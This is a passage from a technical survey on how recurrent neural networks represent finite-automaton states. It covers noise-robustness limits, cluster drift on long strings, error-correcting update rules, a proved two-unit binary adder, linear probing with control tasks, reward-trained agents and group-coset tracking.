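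A packing argument shows that noise limits how many states a network can keep apart. Suppose noise can shift each activation by up to ε at every step. When the network reaches a hidden vector h, noise could move it anywhere in a small cube around h, and the network must still answer every continuation of the input correctly. All vectors in the cube must therefore behave like the same automaton state. Cubes for different states can't overlap, because a vector in both would have to give two different answers to some continuation. With two tanh units and ε = 0.1, the cubes are squares with sides of 0.2 that must fit into a 2.2 by 2.2 area, so the network can keep at most 121 states apart.

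This argument also limits what noisy networks can compute, because a network with a fixed number of units and a fixed amount of noise can have only finitely many states. *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (Casey, 1998) fixes a technical error in Casey's original proof of this limit.

The conditions are demanding because the network has to be right on strings of every length, with noise of limited size at every step. Rounding errors are limited in size, and Tiňo, Horne and colleagues give them as an example of Casey's noise in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*. Gaussian noise isn't limited, because it occasionally produces a very large disturbance. Maass and Sontag proved in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions* that networks with such noise can't recognise many regular languages.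 For example, if noise flips a parity network's state with a probability of 0.001 per step, the network is right about 57% of the time after 1,000 steps.

If a network meets the conditions, extraction with a fine enough grid will find the correct automaton. But the theorem doesn't specify how fine the grid must be, and testing on a finite set of strings can't establish that a network meets the conditions.

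The theorem also doesn't guarantee one cluster per state. A state's region can be in several pieces, or have a shape that no flat boundary separates from its neighbours. The two-unit parity network used earlier is robust, but its Even region contains both (−1, −1) and (1, 1), with Odd vectors elsewhere in the square. The theorem doesn't guarantee one unit per state either, and neither unit in that network gives the parity by itself.

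Casey proved that if a symbol leaves an automaton state unchanged, the network must have an attracting set for that symbol, which draws in nearby vectors as the network reads the symbol repeatedly. In the parity network, the vector (1, −1) is the attracting set for Odd when the symbol is 0. Repeated 1s instead produce a stable cycle between (1, −1) and (1, 1). Tiňo, Horne and colleagues found attracting points and cycles of this kind in their trained networks.

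### Clusters that merge on long inputs

Many trained networks don't meet Casey's conditions. In *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks* (1993), Zeng, Goodman and Smyth trained second-order networks with four or five hidden units on strings of at most 10 to 20 symbols. The hidden vectors formed clear clusters, and running k-means and minimising the resulting automata gave the correct ones. But on longer strings, the clusters in 14 of 15 networks began to merge and eventually became indistinguishable. One network, trained on strings of up to 15 symbols, kept its vectors in separate clusters at first, but on strings of up to 50 they drifted away along curves and collected between the clusters.

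An analyst who looked only at short strings would have found clean clusters, extracted the correct automaton, and concluded that the network had learned it. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues also note that one can extract the correct automaton from a network that fails on long strings. Extracting the correct automaton therefore does not prove that the network has stable states.

Zeng and colleagues first tried rounding the activations after training. This lowered accuracy on one training set from 100% to 85%, because the clusters hadn't formed at the values used for rounding. They then built the rounding into training. At each step, the network passes on 0.8 for every unit whose activation is at least 0.5, and 0.2 for the rest. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of the smooth activation instead.

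With four units, only 16 vectors can pass from one step to the next, so the state cannot drift gradually between them. On Tomita 4, the language of strings without three consecutive 0s, the trained network used six of these vectors. Minimising the resulting six-state automaton gave the correct four-state one, so the network classifies strings of any length correctly. Training took about 30% more passes through the data on average.

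Kolen was unimpressed by the clusters in these networks because the rounding puts them at the corners of a cube, as a digital circuit does. The criticism is fair because the states, though real, come from the design and don't tell us whether ordinary training produces stable states. Das and Mozer's less rigid system, DOLCE, moves each hidden vector towards a set of discrete states that it adjusts during training.

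But smooth networks don't have to drift. Omlin and Giles (1996) proved that second-order networks with sigmoid units can be built to keep their states stable on strings of any length. Training can also produce stable networks. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* describes networks that learned from short strings and often correctly classified every test string, up to length 1,000. The noise-trained networks with saturated units held their states for a million symbols.

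### Which updates can correct an error

Whether a network can correct drift depends on its update rule, as Chung and colleagues showed in May 2026. Their argument about linear parity networks, described earlier, extends to any number of states. Take a sequence of symbols that returns every state to itself, and suppose the combined update is a matrix A times the hidden vector plus a constant. An exact network returns the vectors c and d of any two states to themselves. Subtracting one equation from the other gives:

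A(c − d) = c − d

An error along a direction that separates two states therefore stays the same through the whole sequence. If the new errors in a trained network point in a consistent direction, they add up in proportion to the number of repetitions. For example, if two states are 2 apart and the drift is 0.001 per repetition, a vector reaches the midpoint between them after 1,000 repetitions.

Adding a gate helps only if the gate depends on the old hidden vector. If it depends only on the current symbol, the update for that symbol still multiplies the hidden vector by a matrix and adds a constant, so the theorem still applies. A gate that also depends on the old hidden vector can act differently near different states and pull each vector back to its own state. GRUs and LSTMs have such gates.

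The table shows how long a sequence several one-layer models could handle after training on sequences of up to 60 symbols. Each entry is the greatest tested length, up to 1,000, at which the model was still at least 90% accurate in the best of 81 training runs. A dash means the model didn't learn the task even at the training lengths. The hardest task is to track the order of three objects as the input rearranges them.

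| Model | Can the update correct errors? | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | Order of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3 | no | 200 | 100 | – |
| Gated DeltaNet | no | 1,000 | – | – |
| Gate set by the symbol only | no | 1,000 | 300 | 500 |
| Gate set by symbol and hidden vector | yes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Elman network with tanh | yes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A model that doesn't correct errors may not fail immediately. With two layers, the model with symbol-only gates also reached 1,000 on the hardest task. Parity is a particularly weak test of correction because an error can change sign at every 1 instead of building up. In the multiplying unit that replaces h with 1 − h, an error of 0.1 becomes −0.1 and then 0.1 again, which is too small to confuse two states that are 1 apart.

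Chung and colleagues also measured error correction directly. On the hardest task, they added a small random disturbance to the hidden vector at step 20 and compared the run with an undisturbed one on the same symbols. The difference between the two runs shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps in the tanh network and in the network whose gates depend on the hidden vector. It grew by orders of magnitude in the network whose gates depend only on the symbol. It also shrank in the Mamba models, but only because they shrink all differences, including those between states, much like a contracting untrained network.

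The spread of the clusters gave early warning of failure. The rule of thumb mentioned earlier limits the spread to half the smallest distance between two states' centres. Among the models that crossed this limit, those that crossed it later also failed later, with a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales. These models' output layers tolerated more spread than the rule suggests and typically failed when the spread was about equal to that distance. An analyst can therefore plot the ratio of spread to distance against string length to check whether clusters found on short strings will last.

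### A two-unit adder with proved states

A ratio measured on test strings can't guarantee what happens on longer ones. *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (Anselmi, 2026) gives a proof that covers every length for one small network. The network has two tanh units and adds binary numbers digit by digit from the right.

Anselmi trained such networks with an unusual penalty that is zero when the network gives the correct digit a probability between 0.90 and 0.98. It pushes lower probabilities up and higher ones down. Training can therefore stop changing the weights once the answers are right by a safe margin, and the penalty does not push the units to saturate fully. When the training data was all 256 sums of two numbers of up to four bits, the penalty fluctuated for thousands of rounds and then dropped to zero.

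The proof concerns a version of one trained network with weights that Anselmi simplified by hand. Let S be the number of 1s in the current pair of digits, so S is 0, 1 or 2. The network's entire memory of the past passes through one number, Z, computed from the old activations:

Z = −0.4h₁ − 0.25h₂

The new activations are:

h₁′ = tanh(0.25S + Z − 0.7)

h₂′ = tanh(−2.25S − 8.75Z + 3.5)

The network outputs 1 if 4h₁′ + h₂′ + 1 is above zero, and 0 otherwise. When it adds 1 and 1, both activations start at 0. The first pair of digits has S = 2, which gives activations of (−0.20, −0.76), an output of 0 and a new Z of 0.27. The next pair has S = 0, which gives activations of (−0.41, 0.82) and an output of 1. Read from right to left, the outputs form 10, which is two in binary.

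In the plane of the two activations, the points where Z has a fixed value form a straight line, so a range of values forms a strip. The proof uses two parallel strips, one for no carry, with Z between −0.058 and 0.015, and one for a carry, with Z between 0.21 and 0.283. The line where the output changes divides each strip into a part for output 0 and a part for output 1.

Anselmi then checks what each value of S does to every point in each strip. The table gives the full range of results. The ranges for the activations follow from the two update equations.

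| Old carry | S | New h₁ | New h₂ | New Z | New carry | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.64 to −0.59 | about 1.00 | −0.012 to 0.006 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.47 to −0.41 | 0.81 to 0.94 | −0.049 to −0.038 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.45 to −0.39 | 0.77 to 0.93 | −0.051 to −0.035 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | −0.25 to −0.18 | −0.81 to −0.46 | 0.215 to 0.276 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.24 to −0.17 | −0.84 to −0.53 | 0.226 to 0.277 | 1 | 0 |
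| 1 | 2 | 0.01 to 0.08 | about −1.00 | 0.216 to 0.244 | 1 | 1 |

Every new value of Z falls strictly inside the strip for the correct new carry, and every output is correct. The network starts with Z = 0, which is in the strip for no carry. After one step it is in the correct strip, so the same table applies to the next step and to every step after that. This guarantees correct outputs for strings of any length without testing long ones, because the argument covers every vector in the strips, not just those a test would reach.

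Either unit alone is enough to read the carry. There is a carry exactly when h₁ is above −0.32 or, equivalently, when h₂ is below 0. This fits the earlier result that one threshold unit can hold a carry. By contrast, the output runs 0, 1, 0, 1 along h₁, so the best single threshold on h₁ is right only 75% of the time on random digits. The network's own output rule has to combine the two units.

With three thresholds, though, either h₁ or h₂ alone gives both the carry and the output. By the earlier definition, binary addition has four states, one for each combination of carry and output. Each unit's values therefore fall into four separate bands, one for each state, even though h₁ stays well away from saturation.

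The margins also meet Casey's noise condition. The new Z always stays at least 0.005 inside its strip, and the total that decides the output stays at least 0.046 from zero. Even if noise shifted both activations by up to 0.007 at every step, the carry and the output would remain correct forever. Rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic are thousands of times smaller than that.

For the same reason, slightly different weights also work, and Anselmi concludes that exact solutions fill whole regions of the space of possible weights. This makes it plausible that training can find them, but it doesn't show that any particular trained network is exact. The original networks passed tests on all sums of numbers with up to 14 bits and on long random inputs. Proving that they never fail would require the same kind of check with their own weights.

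The guarantee also applies only inside the strips. Suppose someone sets the activations to (0.2, 1), which the network never reaches by itself. The threshold on h₁ then indicates a carry, and the threshold on h₂ indicates no carry. But the vector belongs to neither state, because the network outputs 0 if the next S is 0, as it would without a carry, and also outputs 0 if the next S is 1, as it would with a carry.

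## What can a trained decoder recover?

A linear decoder can recover the automaton state almost perfectly from most networks that have learned their task well, even when no single unit or cluster shows it. The decoder does worse on networks trained with little data or a weak training signal. A high score needs checking, because the decoder is trained too and may compute part of the state itself.

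### Fitting a linear decoder

The most common linear decoder is logistic regression. It turns a hidden vector h into one score per state:

scores = Ah + b

Each row of the matrix A holds one state's weights, and b holds one constant per state. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Fitting adjusts A and b to raise the probability of the correct state on labelled vectors, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

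With only two states, the decoder needs just one weighted sum. On the two-unit parity network from earlier, it might learn the score 3(u − v − 1). The score is 3 in Odd, which gives Odd a probability of 95%, and −3 in Even, which gives Odd a probability of 5%.

A small example shows how a decoder can find a state that units and clusters hide. Suppose two units have these activations:

u = x + 0.1q

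v = x − 0.1q

Here q is 1 when the state is Odd and −1 when it is Even, and x is unrelated to the state and is spread evenly between −0.8 and 0.8. A single threshold on either unit is right only 56% of the time. K-means with k = 2 groups the vectors by x, which accounts for most of the distance between them, so each cluster is half Odd and half Even. But u − v equals 0.2q, so a decoder with weights of 1 on u and −1 on v cancels x and is always right.

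A linear decoder can also miss a state that the hidden units encode. If it reads only the graded unit from the parity example, it is right at most 75% of the time, because it can only apply a single threshold. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a negative result shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable where the analyst looked.

How well a decoder separates the states also depends on the fitting method. Logistic regression separated them perfectly in 91% of the networks that Muškardin and colleagues surveyed, compared with 74% for linear discriminant analysis, which sets its weights from the average and spread of each state's vectors.

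### Scoring it fairly

In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) fitted the decoder on 70% of runs and tested it on the other 30%. Splitting individual steps at random would have made the test unfair, because neighbouring steps of the same run have nearly identical hidden vectors and would have ended up in both sets.

Some overlap remains even then, because two strings that begin with the same symbols give the same hidden vectors until they differ. If the decoder is fitted on 1,000 random strings of 0s and 1s, about 98% of test strings share their first eight symbols with at least one fitting string. Scoring the decoder only on later steps avoids this problem.

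Accuracy also means little without a baseline. The simplest is the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. For example, an automaton that accepts strings without three consecutive 0s enters a rejecting state when it reads three 0s in a row, and never leaves it. After 20 random symbols, the automaton is in that state 79% of the time, so a decoder that ignores the network can be 79% accurate.

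Allchin corrects for this with a recovery score:

recovery = (acc − maj) / (1 − maj)

Here acc is the decoder's accuracy and maj is the majority-class baseline. A recovery of 0 means the decoder does no better than the baseline, and 1 means it is perfect. In this example, a decoder with 90% accuracy at step 20 has a recovery of (0.90 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79) = 0.52. For the parity of random bits, where the baseline is 50%, the same accuracy gives a recovery of 0.80.

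### Five hundred languages

In 2019, Michalenko and colleagues tested decoders on about 500 regular languages, whose minimal automata had up to 14 states. The closest earlier study, by Tiňo and colleagues, had covered a few languages with two or three states.

Each language was defined by a random regular expression (a pattern that specifies a set of strings). A separate network trained on 1,000 strings for each language, half of them in the language, with labels that showed only whether each whole string belonged. Decoders were then fitted to predict the minimal automaton's state from the network's hidden vector.

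Two linear decoders and two kinds of nonlinear ones, including small neural networks, showed no significant difference in accuracy. The paper describes the accuracy as "in general not very high", and it fell for all of the decoders as the automata grew. Since more flexible decoders didn't help, curved boundaries between the states can't explain the errors.

They thought this was because the networks treated some automaton states as one. To test this, they tried merging every pair of states, kept the merger that gave the highest decoding accuracy, and repeated the process until only two groups were left. Any merger makes decoding easier because the decoder has fewer groups to choose from, so they compared the results with random mergers. Their method reached 90% accuracy with fewer mergers than random merging did, and usually needed to merge only a few states.

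Many mergers were easy to interpret. In a language of simple email addresses, two of the first states to merge both read a run of the letters a to d, at different places in the address. In a language of dates, states at the same position in the string tended to merge.

These mergers can't all be harmless, because a network that is always right needs different hidden vectors for different states. Either the networks made mistakes on strings outside their data, or the states differed in a way the decoders missed. Even a very large nonlinear decoder never fitted all its training vectors without error, which favours the first explanation, but that decoder could also have been poorly trained.

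### Right states, wrong transitions

Michalenko and colleagues used two measures. Let f be the decoder, hₜ the hidden vector, qₜ the automaton state and aₜ the next symbol, and let δ be the automaton's transition table. For each string, the measures give the share of steps at which these equations hold, and they then average over strings:

decoding accuracy: f(hₜ₊₁) = qₜ₊₁

transitional accuracy: f(hₜ₊₁) = δ(f(hₜ), aₜ)

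Transitional accuracy compares each of the decoder's guesses with the state that should follow from its previous guess. If some states have merged, both measures check only whether the two states being compared are in the same group, but the next state is still computed from the decoder's original, unmerged guess.

Four simple cases show how far apart the measures can be on random bits:

| Task | Decoder | Decoding accuracy | Transitional accuracy |
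|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | wrong at random on 10% of steps | 90% | 82% |
| Counting 1s modulo 4, states merged in pairs | names one state for each pair | 100% | 75% |
| Parity | always names the opposite state | 0% | 100% |
| No three consecutive 0s, at step 20 | always says "rejected" | 79% | 100% |

In the first case, a single error makes the transitions into and out of that step wrong. A transition is correct only if the guesses before and after it are both right (81%) or both wrong (1%).

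The second case merges the counts 0 and 1 into one group and 2 and 3 into another. The decoder outputs 0 for the first group and 2 for the second, so its output is always in the right group. When the true count is 1 and the network reads a 1, the count becomes 2, which is in the second group. But the automaton's table maps the decoder's output of 0 to 1, which is still in the first group. The same thing happens at a count of 3, so the decoder gets half of the transitions on a 1 wrong.

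The last two cases show that transitional accuracy isn't enough by itself either. The rejecting state always leads to itself, so a decoder can match the transition table perfectly by always outputting that state, regardless of the hidden units' values.

A related gap appears in transformers, which are not recurrent. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A linear decoder identified the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy, depending on the training routes. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations, but the models scored only 0.05 to 0.50 out of 1 on a test of this. Because of this failure, random detours at 1% of turns cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 69% for the model trained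 on shortest paths.

### Why did the later survey find cleaner states?

Michalenko and colleagues found mediocre accuracy, while the survey by Muškardin and colleagues four years later found almost perfect linear separation. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Michalenko and colleagues | Muškardin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | about 500 | 59 |
| Largest minimal automaton | 14 states | 12 states |
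| Training strings per language | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Source of rejected strings | accepted strings with their symbols rearranged | random strings |
| Goal of training | a threshold accuracy | no validation errors for three rounds in a row |
| Vectors used to score the decoder | held-out | the same as for fitting |

The automata were of similar size, so size can't explain much. The survey scored each decoder on the vectors used to fit it, which is usually a serious flaw but probably matters little here. With two states, a linear decoder can typically fit arbitrary labels on only about twice as many vectors as there are hidden units. Each network had about 10,000 vectors and at most a few hundred units, so memorising the labels could not have produced perfect separation.

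The training data is a more likely cause. Fifty times as many strings give a network far more chances to learn which histories it must keep apart. The rejected strings also matter, because Michalenko and colleagues made them by swapping or shuffling symbols within accepted strings. If every valid address contains one @, for example, no rejected string has two. The network therefore never has to reject a string for a second @ during training, and it may merge states that only such strings would distinguish.

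The survey's stricter training goal and its rule of dropping networks that were less than 80% accurate would also tend to raise its scores, because a network that has learned a slightly wrong automaton scores badly even if its states are clean. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

### Is the decoder doing the work itself?

A decoder can recover a state that the network never computed, by computing it from simpler information in the hidden units. Suppose a network only stores the last ten symbols, each in its own unit. A nonlinear decoder could learn to compute the parity of ten-symbol strings from these units. A linear decoder couldn't, because parity isn't a threshold on a weighted sum of the symbols. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that if the hidden vectors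 preserve all the information in the input, an expressive enough decoder with enough data can learn any task from them.

In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) left GRUs at their random starting weights and trained a nonlinear network to read them. The resulting agents recalled information over hundreds of steps.

Even a linear decoder can read something that only correlates with the state. In a language of dates, the position in a valid string largely determines the state, so a decoder could score well on a network that only counted steps. Networks also carry information that their task doesn't require. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes experiments in which every training example had the same value of some property, so learning it wouldn't have helped with the task. Decoders could still predict the property from the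 network's activations.

Hewitt and Liang proposed to measure how much a decoder can do by itself. They decoded each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. They also built a control task, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a decoder can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as the decoder's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

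| Decoder | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear decoder was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear decoder on the real task, but 21.6 points more accurate on the random one. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear decoder's. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lost almost no accuracy on the real task, so it didn't need most of its capacity there.

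### The limits of control tasks

Control tasks are hard to apply to automata. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of individual words and that their use elsewhere is less clear. An automaton may have only two input symbols, and giving each symbol a random label would test only whether the decoder can recover the last symbol read.

One alternative is to base the control on position in the sequence, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does for language models. One of its controls gives all hidden states at the same position the same random label, which tests whether a decoder can read position. Another shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position. All 50 decoders in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they were reading more than position. On dates, however, shuffling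 would change few labels, so selectivity would be low even if the network encoded the state perfectly.

Selectivity depends on the network as well as the decoder. Hewitt and Liang's figures imply that the same kind of linear decoder has a control accuracy of 71.2% on ELMo's first layer, 65.2% on its second and 75.7% on an untrained LSTM. Random tags are easier to memorise when the activations clearly identify the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy reflects only the decoder, after its own method ranked worst on selectivity and best on another test.

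In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue against preferring simple decoders. If the aim is to measure how much information the activations contain about a property, the best decoder is the most accurate one, however complex, because a less accurate one underestimates the amount. They call the distinction between the network encoding the property and the decoder learning it a false dichotomy. They also point out that activations can't contain more information about a property than the input does.

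An automaton's input string always determines its state, but a recurrent network reading that string can still lose information about the state, because its memory has a fixed size and the string can be arbitrarily long. The amount of information the network retains therefore matters on long strings, and a powerful decoder is the right tool for measuring it. A simple decoder gives better evidence of whether the network has already worked out the state, because the decoder does less of the computation itself.

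Pimentel and colleagues also replace control tasks with control functions, which remove part of the information from the activations. They then measure how much better the full activations predict the property than the reduced ones do. According to Belinkov, later work found the two criteria almost equivalent. For an automaton, a natural version would compare the decoder with one that receives only the last few symbols and the step number. *Excess Separability* similarly requires, in its own setting, both a test with random labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences.

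### When reward doesn't teach the state

The networks described so far learned from correct answers. In July 2026, Allchin tested whether agents that learn only from reward also learn to represent the state. Each agent had to steer a hidden automaton into an accepting state. At each step, the agent chose the next symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment picked one at random. The agent saw every symbol and the time remaining but never the state. It received a reward of 1 if the automaton ended in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

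Because the automaton is known, one can compute the best possible success rate. Let V(q, r) be the chance of success from state q with r steps left, and let c be the probability that the agent controls a step:

V(q, r) = c × maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − c) × averageₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

With no steps left, V is 1 in an accepting state and 0 in any other. On parity, where the goal is an even number of 1s, a perfect agent always succeeds if it controls the last step and half the time if it doesn't, so its success rate is 75%. Random play succeeds 50% of the time, which is 0.67 of the best possible rate.

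The agents were GRUs with 128 hidden units. When Allchin trained the same kind of network to output the state directly, it was 100% accurate, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. The agents therefore had enough capacity to track the state, so any failure when trained with reward was a failure to learn.

The table compares two reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and the stronger PPO, with every choice given equal credit for the final reward. Reward is shown as a fraction of the best possible reward, and the decoder's gain is its accuracy minus the majority-class baseline, in percentage points. In the second task, the symbols form a binary number and the goal is a multiple of 3.

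| Training | Parity: reward | Parity: decoder's gain | Multiple of 3: reward | Multiple of 3: decoder's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C | 0.66 | 1 | 0.51 | 2 |
| PPO | 0.79 | 13 | 0.96 | 34 |
| Naming the state (supervised) | – | about 46 | – | about 60 |

After training with A2C, the agents earned no more reward than random play on parity and barely more on the other task, and the decoder was near chance on both. Five times as much training raised the reward on the other task to 0.95 and the decoder's gain to 34 points, but changed almost nothing on parity.

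Allchin proposes that random symbols erase the effect of early choices on the reward. On parity, a single random symbol makes both final states equally likely, whatever the agent did before. If the agent doesn't react to later symbols, a choice with ten steps to go affects its chance of success only if the agent controls all ten, which happens about one time in 1,000. At the last step its choice matters, but a 1 helps as often as it hurts unless the agent already knows the parity. This explains why learning is slow to start, but doesn't prove that the agent can never learn.

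Parity belongs to a class called permutation automata, in which no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. If two histories lead to different states in such an automaton, they still do after the same symbols are added to both. A machine whose state records only the last symbol is not in this class, because each symbol takes both of its states to the same next state.

To test whether this property predicts failure, Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and trained five PPO agents on each. An automaton failed the state test if the average recovery score was below 0.5. An automaton that passed counted as solved if its agents also earned at least 0.85 of the best possible reward.

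| Type of automaton | Number | Failed the state test | State recovered, low reward | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The permutation automata failed 83% of the time and the others 40%. These rates wouldn't hold for automata in general, because Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata that were likely to be hard.

The failures don't seem to come from a poor choice of decoder. Of the 106 automata that failed, 103 still failed with a nonlinear decoder, and 102 still failed when the decoder used runs of random play instead of the agents' own runs. With pass marks between 0.3 and 0.7, the number of failures ranged from 86 to 116, but at least three quarters were always permutation automata. Some of the automata had redundant states, which an agent doesn't need to distinguish. Merging states that always have the same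 best play changed none of the results.

Of the 106 automata that failed the state test, only two had agents that earned at least 0.85 of the best possible reward, and the median was 0.48. Most of these agents had not learned the task well, so their results are little evidence that competent agents often do without the state.

Storing a state is much easier to learn than updating one. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), GRU agents saw their own state, one of three, only at the first step. A linear decoder recovered it with 100% accuracy at all ten steps, in ten training runs. These agents only had to store a value, while Allchin's had to compute a new one after every symbol.

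Better observations can also help. On a task where the goal was a multiple of 5, Allchin added an extra symbol at every step that identified the current state 10% of the time and was random otherwise. The agents' reward rose from 0.50 to 0.90, and the decoder's gain rose from 14 to 38 points.

A readable state with poor reward was more common than high reward without a readable state. When the goal was to end with the symbols 1000, the decoder beat its baseline by 62 points, but the agents earned only 0.41 of the best possible reward.

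## What if the network tracks different states from the ones sought?

A readout can then score badly even when the network's states are clear, or score perfectly but fail to show what the network has learned. The network can distinguish input histories that the minimal automaton treats as one state, or merge states that the automaton keeps separate. It can also store a count or a probability, for which no finite list of states exists. The table shows what an analyst looking for the automaton's states would typically see.

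| What the network does | Unit readout | Clustering | Linear decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps copies of a state | a unit can differ between copies | more clusters than states | can be perfect, but can't reveal the copies |
| Merges states | can't separate merged states | fewer clusters than states | has to guess among merged states |
| Stores a count | one unit can give the count | longer strings need more clusters | has no label for counts it never saw |
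| Stores a probability | activation varies within a state | no natural boundaries | limited by the evidence in the input |

### A tree that folds into an automaton

To see where copies come from, van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton from a parity network after every pass through the training data. The network had 100 ReLU units and trained on all strings of up to 10 symbols. They first gave each string its own state, represented by the network's hidden vector after reading that string. They then merged states whose vectors were closer than 1% of the vectors' standard deviation, and found the transitions by running the network for one more symbol. Unlike minimising the automaton, this procedure keeps states that behave identically separate if their vectors are far enough apart.

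At first the automaton had few states and random outputs, because small initial weights put the hidden vectors close together. As the network learned, the automaton grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every string. Like a lookup table, the tree had an answer for each training string but no rule for longer ones. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once every transition led to an existing state, the error dropped simultaneously on strings of all lengths.

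Merging can be the fastest way to reduce the error. Suppose two histories need the same answers from now on, and the network handles only one of them correctly. Nearby vectors produce similar outputs, so moving the other vector closer also improves its answers. In van Rossem and Saxe's simplified model of two nearby vectors, they merge only if their correct answers agree on every continuation in the training data and

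C < N × Gⁿ⁻ᵐ

N is the number of those continuations, n is the length of the shortest one, and m is the length of the shorter history. G, which is below 1, is the factor by which the untrained network shrinks distances at each step, and C depends on the architecture. If G is 0.1, one more symbol in the shorter history makes the right side ten times larger for the same N, so long histories merge more easily than short ones.

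The experiments fit this model well. All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every future answer, and no pair merged unless both histories had reached a minimum length. The average distance between hidden vectors kept growing during training, so the mergers were not a side effect of all the vectors shrinking below a fixed cutoff. Networks with tanh units and randomly generated tasks gave similar results.

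Many copies of the same state survive because short histories often never merge. The final parity automaton had far more than two states, but minimising it gave the two-state machine. Other recurrent networks also hold extra information. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports that 60 LSTMs and GRUs trained on simulated walks held the information they needed within a larger space of activations, and that these activations also varied in other ways.

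A linear decoder's perfect score on short strings doesn't show whether the network has memorised answers or learned a general method. The parity network's own output layer is a linear decoder, and it is right on every training string whether the network holds a tree or a folded automaton. Networks trained with too little data or larger initial weights fitted all their training strings but stayed trees, and did no better than chance on strings of 100 symbols.

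### When the folded automaton is right at every length

For parity, suppose that each state can be reached by a training string of at most nine symbols. The network classifies that string correctly, so the state's output gives the correct parity. Adding a 0 or a 1 makes another training string, which the network also classifies correctly. Every 1 must therefore change the output and every 0 must keep it, so the automaton is correct at all lengths.

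Tasks whose output doesn't identify the state need more. Van Rossem and Saxe say that it is enough to train on all strings up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's automaton, but copies can break this rule. Take the task of saying whether the number of 1s is a multiple of three, which has three states. Suppose a network has learned this machine, in which a 0 never changes the state:

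| State | Answer | Next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| S0 (start) | yes | S1 |
| S1 | no | S2 |
| S2 | no | S3 |
| S3 | yes | S2 |

The machine is correct on every string of up to four symbols, but after five 1s it is in S3 and wrongly outputs "yes". Two machines with j and k states must be equivalent if they agree on all strings of up to j + k − 2 symbols, which is five here. The more copies a network keeps, the longer the strings needed for this guarantee.

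As with the proofs by Papazov and colleagues, the guarantee covers only the extracted automaton, not the network itself.

### Which states can a network merge?

A network can also track too few states and still update them without error. Zhang and Li studied this in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026), using tasks based on groups. A group is a set of reversible changes that can be applied in sequence, such as all the ways to rearrange a row of objects.

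Consider three cups, A, B and C, in a row. Each input rearranges the positions, for example by swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2, and the state is the current order of the cups. There are six orders. A network that remembers only where A is would sort them into three classes:

| Position of A | Possible orders |
|---|---|
| 1 | ABC, ACB |
| 2 | BAC, CAB |
| 3 | BCA, CBA |

Mathematicians call these classes right cosets. Let H be the set of changes that leave A in place, which consists of doing nothing and exchanging B and C. The coset of a state q, written Hq, contains every result of applying a member of H first and then q. An input x moves every state in Hq to the class H(qx), so the network can follow the position of A indefinitely without tracking the order of B and C. If it has to output the full order, it will be right half the time, or 1/|H| of the time in the general case of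 |H| states per class.

Most other groupings lose information needed for later updates. Suppose the network stores only which cup is in position 1. ABC and ACB then count as one state, but swapping positions 1 and 2 turns them into BAC and CAB, which have different cups in position 1. The network can't compute the new state because it did not store which cup was in position 2. Zhang and Li prove that right cosets are the only classes of group states that can be updated exactly from the class and the next input.

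### Twenty classes of three states

Zhang and Li's main example is the group A5, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. They trained three LSTMs and three GRUs, each with about 3.2 million weights, to read 100 random rearrangements and name the combined result after each one.

All six networks went through a stage with accuracy near one third, when each tracked the positions of two particular objects. These positions define 5 × 4 = 20 classes. The other three objects can fill the remaining positions in six ways, but only three of these take an even number of swaps, so each class contains three states.

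An accuracy of one third could have other causes, so Zhang and Li also examined the wrong answers. On average, 97% of them were in the correct class. Only two of the 59 possible wrong answers are in that class, so random errors would be in it about 3% of the time.

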